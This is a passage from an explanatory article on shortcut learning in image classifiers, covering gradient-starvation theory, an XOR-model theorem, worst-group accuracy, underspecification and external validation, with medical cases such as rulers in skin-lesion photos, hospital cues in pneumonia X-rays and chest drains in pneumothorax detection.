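*Gradient Starvation* defines this formally. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ in the data, as the network represents it, and let $z_j^*$ be how strongly the finished network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that making one feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the other. The paper proves that this happens between two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is almost a linear function of its parameters, a simplification known as the neural tangent kernel regime. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses the same simplification to prove that a network learns the spurious feature faster at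 the start, provided that the feature is strong and frequent enough compared with the true one.

Starvation matters less when the cue has more exceptions. In the 1,000-lesion example, suppose another feature would mark every cancer correctly. If the network gives every lesion a 30% chance of being malignant, the pushes towards that feature add up to 420 (0.7 from each malignant image and 0.3 from each benign one). If it has learned the ruler, and gives a 72% chance to lesions with one and 16% to those without, the pushes still add up to 302, a drop of little more than a quarter. Half of that 302 comes from the 190 exceptions, which are malignant lesions without a ruler and benign lesions with one. If rulers appeared in 99% of the malignant images and 1% of the benign ones, the total after learning the ruler would be only about 20.

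One of the experiments in *Gradient Starvation* is weaker evidence for starvation than it looks. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. In training, the digit's colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the data and 80% in the other. In the test, it matched only 10% of the time. Accuracy fell from 91.1% in training to 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey digits got 73.0% in the same test. But colour matched the label in about 85% of the training images and shape in at most 75%, so colour was the better guide whenever the two disagreed. A network that minimised its training error would therefore have relied on colour even without starvation.

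A test with celebrity photographs fits the theory better. The network had to tell blond hair from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. Hair colour is visible in the picture, so being male should hardly matter. Yet the network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. After training with a modified penalty meant to counteract starvation, it classified at least 83.2% of the images in every group correctly, including blond men, so it could learn to recognise most of them. Its overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

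*Gradient Starvation* points out that starvation can also help, since ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature works as well in use as it did in training.

### Does a larger network make it worse?

A larger network has more capacity both to learn the true feature and to memorise the exceptions. Training on the 120 malignant images without a ruler should make the network rely on the lesion itself. If it can instead store some accidental detail of each image, it can fit them all and still learn little about melanoma. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argued in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that having more parameters than the data require makes the problem worse, and memorisation is a likely reason. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* makes a similar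 point about coloured digits. A part of the network that responds only to colour cannot separate two training images that have the same colour and different labels, so some other connections must fit noise.

In the experiment with the blurred feature, the networks got between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples right but only about 95% of new ones, so they had fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. However, size made little difference, with test accuracy staying between 94.0% and 94.9% for hidden layers of 100, 200 and 300 units. In another test by Shah and colleagues, a network with 2,000 hidden units still used one simple feature and none of the 249 complex ones. These networks are small by current standards, and the tests show only that extra width did not remove the bias on artificial data.

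### The XOR theorem of 2026

Most of these proofs treat the network as nearly linear or give it features that each predict the label on their own. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analyse a small nonlinear network from start to finish on a task where the true feature combines two inputs.

Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, all either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is

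$$y = -x_1 x_2$$

so it is $+1$ when the first two numbers differ and $-1$ when they are the same. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") function. Neither number is any use without the other, as if two traits of a mole meant cancer only when exactly one of them was present. The third number, $x_3$, plays the part of the ruler. It equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of the examples, so a small $\lambda$ means a strong correlation. The other numbers are noise.

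The network has two layers. Each of its $p$ neurons computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative (a step called ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight $a_j$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j=1}^{p} a_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x)$$

The sign of $f(x)$ is the network's answer. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, and here every batch is new. The penalty is two-class cross-entropy.

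All weights start small and random. If a neuron has a positive output weight and a negative weight on $x_3$, the cue pushes the answer the wrong way. In a very short first phase, training corrects this by flipping the sign of the weight on $x_3$ where necessary, until it matches the sign of the output weight in every neuron.

The weight on the cue then grows exponentially, because each step adds an amount proportional to its current size. The weights for the XOR feature grow the same way, and nothing suppresses them yet. But each step also adds a small fixed amount to the weights, and this amount is about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller for the XOR feature than for the cue, or 100 times smaller with 10,000 inputs. The cue therefore gets a large head start, and by the end of this phase the network's answer is almost always $x_3$.

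The last phase takes up most of the training. The network is now right about nearly all examples, and increasingly confident. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the weight on the cue, $w_{\text{sp}}$, changes at each step by about

$$\eta\, w_{\text{sp}}\big(1-\lambda-\psi(\bar\gamma)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's score favours the answer that the cue indicates, and $\psi(\bar\gamma)$ is that score turned into a probability. The cue is right in a share $1-\lambda$ of the examples, so its weight grows until the network's confidence in it matches that share. Meanwhile, the upper limit on the XOR feature's growth contains the factor $e^{-\bar\gamma}$, which shrinks quickly as confidence rises. This is much like gradient starvation, but LaBonte and Muthukumar derive it without treating the network as linear.

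By the theorem, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on examples where it is wrong. This holds even after as many training steps as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no cue.

The proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so the share of exceptions must shrink towards zero as the number of inputs, $d$, grows. The 1,000-lesion example does not meet this condition, because the ruler is misleading for 19% of the lesions however detailed the photographs are. The result also covers only two-layer networks with inputs of $\pm1$, one true feature and one spurious feature. Every batch is new, so the network never trains on the same example twice and cannot memorise the exceptions, whereas developers of medical classifiers usually have a limited number of images and train on them many times.

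### Does the network learn the true feature in the end?

The theories disagree about whether the network also learns complex features, or at least they describe different conditions. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, the complex features did not influence the finished network. LaBonte and Muthukumar reach a similar result when exceptions are extremely rare, but not when their share is constant. In simulations with a large enough $\lambda$, the weight on the cue first grew and then shrank, and several neurons learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps, but the network still kept the cue in a separate set of neurons.

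They have no full proof for this case, but they calculate what would happen in a single idealised neuron. Once the cue's weight has settled, the true feature grows exponentially at the rate

$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

This gives a rate of about 0.40 if 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 if 1% are, and 0.014 if 0.1% are. The rate is never zero, so the true feature always overtakes the cue eventually. But it grows almost 30 times more slowly with 0.1% exceptions than with 10%, and developers may well stop training before it overtakes the cue.

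*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* presents SGD more favourably. In its experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour quickly, and the digit's shape became dominant only later. The paper treats training images as players in a game, each strengthening either a "core" or a "shortcut" part of the network. It concludes that training on all images at once favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the true feature. Smaller batches did reduce the bias towards colour in its experiments, but adding random noise to the images increased it.

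This result seems to contradict the XOR theorem, in which SGD with batches learns the shortcut, but both can be correct because their assumptions differ. The theorem requires very large batches, which leave little randomness in each step and so come close to training on all the data at once. The game-theoretic account assumes that the network already has separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and it uses a different penalty, the squared error. The difference between the results matters considerably in practice, because methods that retrain only a network's last layer work only if the network has already learned the true feature.

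In the dataset that Nauta and colleagues studied, no malignant image had a coloured patch, so no training example limited how strongly the network could count a patch towards "benign". But more than half of the benign images had no patch either, so the network had to use something else, most plausibly the lesion, to separate those from the malignant ones. This would explain why it still recognised most benign lesions after the researchers removed the patches.

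## Why does a good test score not rule it out?

A random held-out test set has nearly the same correlations as the collection it comes from. If the developers in the 1,000-lesion example set aside 200 images, they can expect about 60 malignant ones, 36 of them with a ruler, and 140 benign ones, 14 of them with a ruler. A larger test set would make the score more precise but no better at exposing a shortcut, because its ruler rates would be even closer to the collection's 60% for malignant images and 10% for benign ones.

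The simplest shortcut is a rule that labels a lesion malignant if the photo includes a ruler and benign if it doesn't. On the 200 held-out images, this rule correctly labels 36 of the 60 cancers and 126 of the 140 benign lesions, so it is right on 162 of the 200. The table compares these results with those at two clinics where 30% of lesions are also malignant but photographic habits differ.

| Where the ruler-only rule is used | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC |
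|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test set | 60% | 90% | 81% | 0.75 |
| Clinic that always includes a ruler | 100% | 0% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Clinic that never includes a ruler | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.5 |

In each clinic, the rule gives every lesion the same score, so every pair of patients is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. Accuracy is misleading in the clinic without rulers, where it falls by only 11 percentage points even though the rule misses every cancer.

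### Groups and worst-group accuracy

A group consists of the examples that share one combination of label and cue, so the lesions form four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Suppose a second classifier ignores rulers and gets 81% of the lesions right in each group:

| Group | Images | Ruler-only rule | Classifier that ignores rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
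| Malignant, ruler | 180 | 100% | 81% |
| Malignant, no ruler | 120 | 0% | 81% |
| Benign, ruler | 70 | 0% | 81% |
| Benign, no ruler | 630 | 100% | 81% |
| All images | 1,000 | 81% | 81% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 81% |

The two have the same overall accuracy because it is an average that weights each group by its size:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\text{accuracy}_g$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $n$ is the total. Ruler and label disagree in only 190 of the 1,000 images. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls such examples "bias-conflicting". The ruler-only rule gets all of them wrong and still scores 81%. If rulers appeared in 99% of the malignant images and 1% of the benign ones, there would be only 10 exceptions, and the same useless rule would score 99%. A stronger correlation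 therefore makes a network more likely to learn the shortcut and makes the shortcut harder to notice in the test. In a real case, the network that judged hair colour in celebrity photographs did well on average even though it did badly on blond men, who were a small group.

To calculate worst-group accuracy, somebody first has to suspect the cue and record which images contain it. The figures are also least reliable for the smallest groups. The 200 held-out images include only about 14 benign lesions with a ruler, and if a classifier gets 7 of them right, its true accuracy on such lesions could plausibly be from about 25% to 75%.

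### Underspecification

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have no reason to prefer either classifier in the table. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data. The model a developer gets may depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and other random steps in training.

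To test this on images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, on a large collection of everyday photographs called ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed. They had nearly the same accuracy on held-out photographs, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average accuracy was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A copy's held-out accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on images corrupted in such ways. In another stress test, which used photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only 0.2 points.

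Their medical experiment used ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. The AUC varied more between copies on 287 photographs from the new camera than on 3,712 standard test photographs (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave risk estimates that matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well on the four familiar cameras, but how well they matched it differed markedly on the new one. Ten skin-condition classifiers gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between classifiers on some skin types than overall, but only one of the four types examined showed a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), and one such result in four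 comparisons is not very surprising.

These experiments show that copies with equal held-out scores can behave differently on pixelated images or images from a new camera. They don't show that each copy had learned a different shortcut, because these changes are not spurious cues like the ruler.

Copies often differ in accuracy on a particular ordinary test set, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) attributes most of this difference to the limited number of test images, which limits what one can conclude from it. The copies are almost equally accurate on the whole population from which the images come. The paper also reports that this no longer holds under distribution shift, which fits the results of D'Amour and colleagues.

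Differences between copies also make it harder to tell which of two medical classifiers is better. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected results from medical-imaging studies that had trained the same model with several seeds. The standard deviation of the scores across seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then simulated comparisons between classifiers, using 0.01 as a typical value. With fewer than 300 test cases, even a lead of 6 percentage points in accuracy had more than a 5% chance of being false. But the test sets behind their estimates had at most 188 cases, so part of the variation may have been test-set noise, and they expect less variation in larger test sets.

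Underspecification explains the problem only if a network could score as well without the cue. If a ruler gives information about the diagnosis that the lesion's appearance doesn't, the model with the best held-out score has to use the ruler. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and give surgical ink as an example, although the Heidelberg experiments left open whether that network had learned a link between ink and cancer. In a structural failure, all trained copies of a model should go wrong in much the same way, so training more of them and picking the best would not help. If the problem is underspecified, researchers could use a stress test to find a copy that ignores the ruler and is just as accurate on held-out data.

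### External validation

One way to look for photographs in which rulers are no longer associated with cancer is external validation, which means testing the model on data from a different place, device or period. *Navigating the landscape of multimodal AI in medicine* (2024), a review of 432 papers on models that combine several kinds of medical data, found that 82% of the studies did no external validation.

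Testing at a second hospital exposes a shortcut only if the cue and the label are related differently there. If its doctors also measure the lesions that worry them, rulers may again appear with 60% of malignant and 10% of benign lesions. The ruler-only rule then has an AUC of 0.75 at this hospital too. If only 5% of the lesions there are malignant, its accuracy even rises from 81% to 88.5%, because the rule does better on benign lesions and they now make up a larger share. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes the same effect with coloured digits. Models trained with standard methods had high accuracy on two sets of images where colour was linked to the label in the same direction, with strengths of 90% and 80%, but poor accuracy on a third set where the link was reversed.

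A fall in the score doesn't prove that the network uses a shortcut, because the second hospital may have harder cases. In the first example, the network had an AUC of 0.89 on the six patients, and the healthy ones scored 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose family doctors near the second hospital send home everyone with an obviously harmless mole, so that its healthy patients score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The patients with cancer still score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, but they now rank higher in only seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC falls to 0.78 even if the network has never used a ruler.

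*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) deals with such differences by measuring how closely patients at the external hospital resemble those in the development data. Prediction errors increased as patients became less similar, more strongly at some hospitals than at others. Looking separately at the similar patients could change the conclusion, suggested by the usual comparison, that the model was unfit for use elsewhere.

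Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, tested whether missing data could instead explain a model's poor results at other hospitals. Their model predicted blood pressure from hospital records. In the original database, its $R^2$ for systolic pressure was 0.248, which means that it explained about a quarter of the variation. It did badly on records from other hospitals, where Azam and Singh had to fill in estimates for some missing measurements. They repeated the test with only the 16 measurements available in both databases, and the $R^2$ was −0.115, which is worse than predicting the average for everyone. Filled-in values cannot explain this result, but a shortcut could, and so could differences in patients or record-keeping.

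External results vary so much that their average is a poor guide to any one model. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared internal and external performance in 77 studies. External performance was 6% lower on average, but individual results ranged from 4% higher to 44% lower. In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, nine studies with external validation had a combined sensitivity of 0.90, close to the 0.92 of twenty studies without it. Yet the 95% prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result should fall, ran from 0.32 to 0.99.

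### Do held-out and shifted accuracy rise together?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that the models that did best on held-out data often did best under distribution shift too, although they could still lose a good deal of accuracy. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy under the shift. With the axes rescaled to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%, the points often lay almost on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models and a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, the line had an $R^2$ of 0.996. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on images from later years, it was 0.984.

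The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used for tumour recognition. Models that scored 95% on held-out images scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. The range remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten training runs, so the random seed cannot fully explain it.

Some researchers concluded from the straight lines that harmful spurious correlations are uncommon in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* disputes this, arguing that in most popular datasets, the harmful cue stays the same between training and test. If two hospitals use rulers in the same way, a model that relies more on rulers may do better at both, and the points will lie on a rising line even though every model uses the shortcut.

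Averages can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Held-out accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a program to search the fifth collection for a subset on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse, and checked it on models not used in the search. On the resulting 55,000 images (77%), the correlation was −0.60. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

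Most of the images can show the opposite of the overall pattern. Suppose 77% of the images are selected, and model A is right on 70% of them and 60% of the rest, while model B is right on 68% and 80%. Model B is better overall, with 71% against 68%, but worse on the selected images, though only by two points. A correlation of −0.60 doesn't show how large the harm is or which cue is involved, and Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge that many of the features may be impossible for people to recognise. Such subsets also varied greatly in size, and the largest one they found in a set of object pictures in different artistic styles contained only 6% of the images. In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the rising line "can be an artifact" of averaging, whereas an earlier version had "is often an artifact".

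They also tried models that learn from images and text together, without training them on these datasets. These models showed clearly positive correlations even on the selected images. They may still use shortcuts, since both sets of images could be equally unfamiliar to them, or both could have been in their original training data.

Errors in the training labels can reverse the relation too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), when few labels were wrong, models that did better on held-out coloured digits also did better under a shift, but when many were wrong, they did worse under the shift. In an experiment with satellite images, the relation stayed positive despite wrong labels if training stopped before the network had fitted them all.

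Researchers may also miss a reversal because of the models they choose to compare. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, went back to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed in their random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, versions with higher held-out accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in held-out accuracy were small, but the trend became obvious when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. When they plotted all ten networks together and included only the versions trained for ten passes, the trend disappeared. They found similar reversals, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. In these cases, a developer who keeps the version with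 the highest held-out accuracy would discard the one that works best on the new data.

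## Where else have classifiers been caught doing this?

The evidence on rulers is thin, but researchers have tested other cues much more thoroughly. Many of the best-documented cases involve chest X-rays, where the cue is often something in the image that reveals which hospital took it.

### The hospital as a cue for pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and also tested them on X-rays from Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Zech and colleagues partly attributed the gap to the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were portable scans of inpatients too unstable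 to go to the radiology department. The labelling also differed, because a Mount Sinai X-ray counted as positive even if the radiologist had only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

In this collection, coming from Mount Sinai works like having a ruler in the photograph. About 91% of the images with pneumonia came from there, but only 20% of those without it, so by the earlier formula a rule that uses only the hospital should have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this rule on their test images and got 0.861. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because about 73% of its pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank those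 pairs correctly.

A high combined AUC does not prove that the network learned to do this. Another network was trained only on Mount Sinai images, so it could not have learned that pneumonia was rarer at NIH. Its AUC was 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.717 at NIH, but 0.862 on the two together. It may have given Mount Sinai patients higher scores because they were sicker.

Better evidence comes from an experiment with artificial collections. Each collection had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

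| Pneumonia rate in the collection | AUC on held-out images | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% at NIH, 1% at Mount Sinai | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% at NIH, 0.1% at Mount Sinai | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The held-out AUC rose whenever the hospital became a better predictor of the diagnosis, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia, but none of this gain carried over to Indiana. Whether the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is less certain, because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. The Indiana 95% confidence interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps with the interval for the network with the lowest AUC (0.552 to 0.730).

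The main network scored 0.931 on held-out images and 0.815 in Indiana, and the 0.931 was the misleading figure. Networks trained at only one of the hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so training on both may well have helped there.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, was wrong on only 14 of 30,450 test images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray were a strong clue. But in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would not hide the hospital.

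Using data from a single hospital may not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% in the ward images and 32.8% in the emergency ones. Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed.

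### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Some datasets for detecting COVID-19 had an even stronger link between source and diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, cite six studies whose developers took positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Any systematic difference between the sources then matched the label perfectly.

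To reproduce this, DeGrave and colleagues took positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific papers and websites, and negative images from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. They built a second dataset from images taken in one region of Spain. They expected it to contain fewer shortcuts, although its positive and negative images still came from separate collections and periods. They then trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) reports that the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other.

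DeGrave and colleagues checked some other possible causes of such a fall. The performance of simpler networks fell as much. The images from scientific papers might also have shown unusually clear signs of disease, so the researchers relabelled the Spanish images and counted only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

The researchers also edited the images. X-rays usually carry a letter marking the left or right side of the body, and the letter's style differed between the sources. When they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative one and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. In 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, the effect was rarely as large (p = 0.005 and p = 0.001). Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised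 the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the letters and the patient's position can change the network's output, but not by how much on average.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, because about half of it disappeared on new data and part of the rest may come from shortcuts that work on both the old and new data. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets. The researchers did not measure how much such cues added, so the share they attribute to real disease is an inference.

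*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* compared the sharpness and contrast of positive and negative images in four COVID-19 collections. It found differences in COVIDx, which computer scientists had assembled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated. One of those three supplied the positive images in DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset. The two papers' findings are compatible, because combining two collections can create a link that neither has alone, and letters and body position are different cues from sharpness.

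### Which laboratory prepared the slide?

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin slices of tissue, which laboratories stain with two dyes and scan. The Cancer Genome Atlas is a public archive of more than 20,000 such images from many institutions. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) used the archive's slides from over 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer. Their networks could tell which institution had submitted a slide, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standard methods of evening out the colours lowered the AUC only modestly.

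Differences between the patients do not seem to explain this well. A network given only clinical characteristics, such as age and tumour stage, identified the institution with an average AUC of 0.623.

To see how much this mattered for medical predictions, Howard and colleagues compared two tests. In both, they split the data into three parts, trained networks on two, tested them on the third, and rotated the parts. The usual test put slides from the same institution into both training and test data, while the stricter one kept each institution's slides in a single part. In the usual test, networks could predict 56 features of the patients or tumours. In the stricter test, the AUC fell for 51 of them, and 20 were no longer detectable.

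How far the AUC fell depended on the feature being predicted. For genetic ancestry in breast cancer, it dropped from 0.798 to 0.507, which is close to guessing. For RHOA mutations in head and neck cancer, it dropped from 0.733 to 0.470. It hardly changed for features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. We would expect this pattern if the networks relied on traces of the institution mainly when the tissue gave them little information.

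A lower score on the stricter test does not always mean that a model relied on a shortcut. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the test can also hide a true biological link that exists at only one institution, and that scores for rare mutations may change by chance. They tested the shortcut explanation more directly on slides from the University of Chicago, the only institution where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained on other slides from there wrongly assigned African ancestry more often than networks trained without any of the institution's slides. But the comparison included only three patients of European ancestry, so it is weak evidence.

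A network can pick up signs of which institution a slide came from without being trained to do so. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design, one trained on everyday objects and the other on recognising cancer types in this archive. A slide's institution, out of more than 140, could be identified with 70% accuracy from the first network's features and over 86% from the second's. Cancer training seems to have made the institution easier to identify, although part of the gain might reflect real differences in which cancers each institution contributed.

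### Chest drains and technicians' labels

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A drain in an X-ray is a good sign that the patient has or had a pneumothorax, but it appears only after somebody has diagnosed the condition. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), a radiologist looked through a network's errors on NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the patients with a pneumothorax had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

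These three figures are not quite consistent. If the healthy images had been the same in each calculation, the overall AUC would have been about 0.91, the average of 0.94 and 0.77 weighted by the number of patients. The paper does not explain this discrepancy. The study also did not remove the drains from any images, and patients with drains may have had larger pneumothoraces that were easier to see. The gap is a serious clinical problem whatever its cause, because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a patient with a drain is already receiving treatment.

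*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence that networks use the drain. In CheXpert, another large collection of chest X-rays, networks detected pneumothorax better in one sex than in the other (p < 0.001), and the proportion of patients with drains also differed by sex. When the researchers balanced the data so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer significant (p > 0.1). They conclude that drains caused much of the gap. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the gap disappeared, but the change is hard to explain if the networks ignored drains.

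External validation would probably not reveal that a network relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, since hospitals everywhere treat the condition with drains. Zech and colleagues made this point in 2018 and warned that a network might miss untreated patients in an emergency department because they have no drain.

The labels that technicians add to X-rays seem to matter less, at least in images of arms and hands. Paul Yi and colleagues trained networks to separate normal from abnormal X-rays, using 40,561 images, according to Health Imaging. Medical Xpress (2021) reported that the AUC was 0.844 with the original images and 0.857 after the researchers covered the labels (p = 0.02). With the labels alone it was 0.638, so the labels contained information about the diagnosis. Heat maps also showed that the image areas with the most influence on the network shifted from the labels to the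 bones once the labels were covered.

Yi and colleagues ran the study behind the Physics World article that described the skin-cancer classifier as a ruler detector. The study's results are less dramatic than the article's title, which describes diagnosis as "confounded by image labels". Covering the labels raised the AUC by only 0.013, so the labels had not improved the original network's overall performance. They could not determine which aspect of the labels was linked to the diagnosis.

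### Knees, beer and beans

A team at Dartmouth Health showed how easily a network can find cues for something that an X-ray should not reveal. The team used more than 25,000 knee X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinics, along with the patients' own reports of what they ate and drank. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) reports that networks predicted which patients avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63 and which avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, so Dartmouth Health exaggerated when it called such results "highly accurate".

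The likely explanation is that the X-rays reveal other facts about the patient. ZME Science reported that the team's networks could also recognise the clinic, the machine's manufacturer, and the patient's sex and race. The group had already warned in an earlier paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), that recognising the clinic could be a shortcut to predicting patients' outcomes.

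Several weak links of this kind could add up. If women made up 65% of the patients who avoid beer and 45% of those who drink it, a rule that used only sex would have an AUC of 0.60. An expert who could tell male from female knees, and knew which sex drinks more beer, would also do better than guessing, although *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* argues that a model with any real understanding could not have done the task.

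When the researchers removed differences in manufacturer or clinic, the networks still found a signal, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*. Brandon Hill, one of the researchers, said that a network prevented from learning one cue will learn another that it had previously ignored. The networks could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. But the team cautioned that the fact that a network can learn a variable does not prove that it uses it in another task. The study therefore lists plausible sources for the beer and bean predictions but does not establish how much each contributed.

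### A watermark, a husky and a tank

The best-known case outside medicine is a classifier that recognised horses partly by a watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues described it in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019). The classifier used an older technique than deep networks and learned from a standard collection of everyday photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a line of text in a corner naming their source. Heat maps highlighted this text, so the researchers tested its effect by editing pictures. When they removed the text, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Both edits changed the result, which is good evidence that the classifier had learned the cue. It must have used something else for the four fifths of horse pictures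 that had no text.

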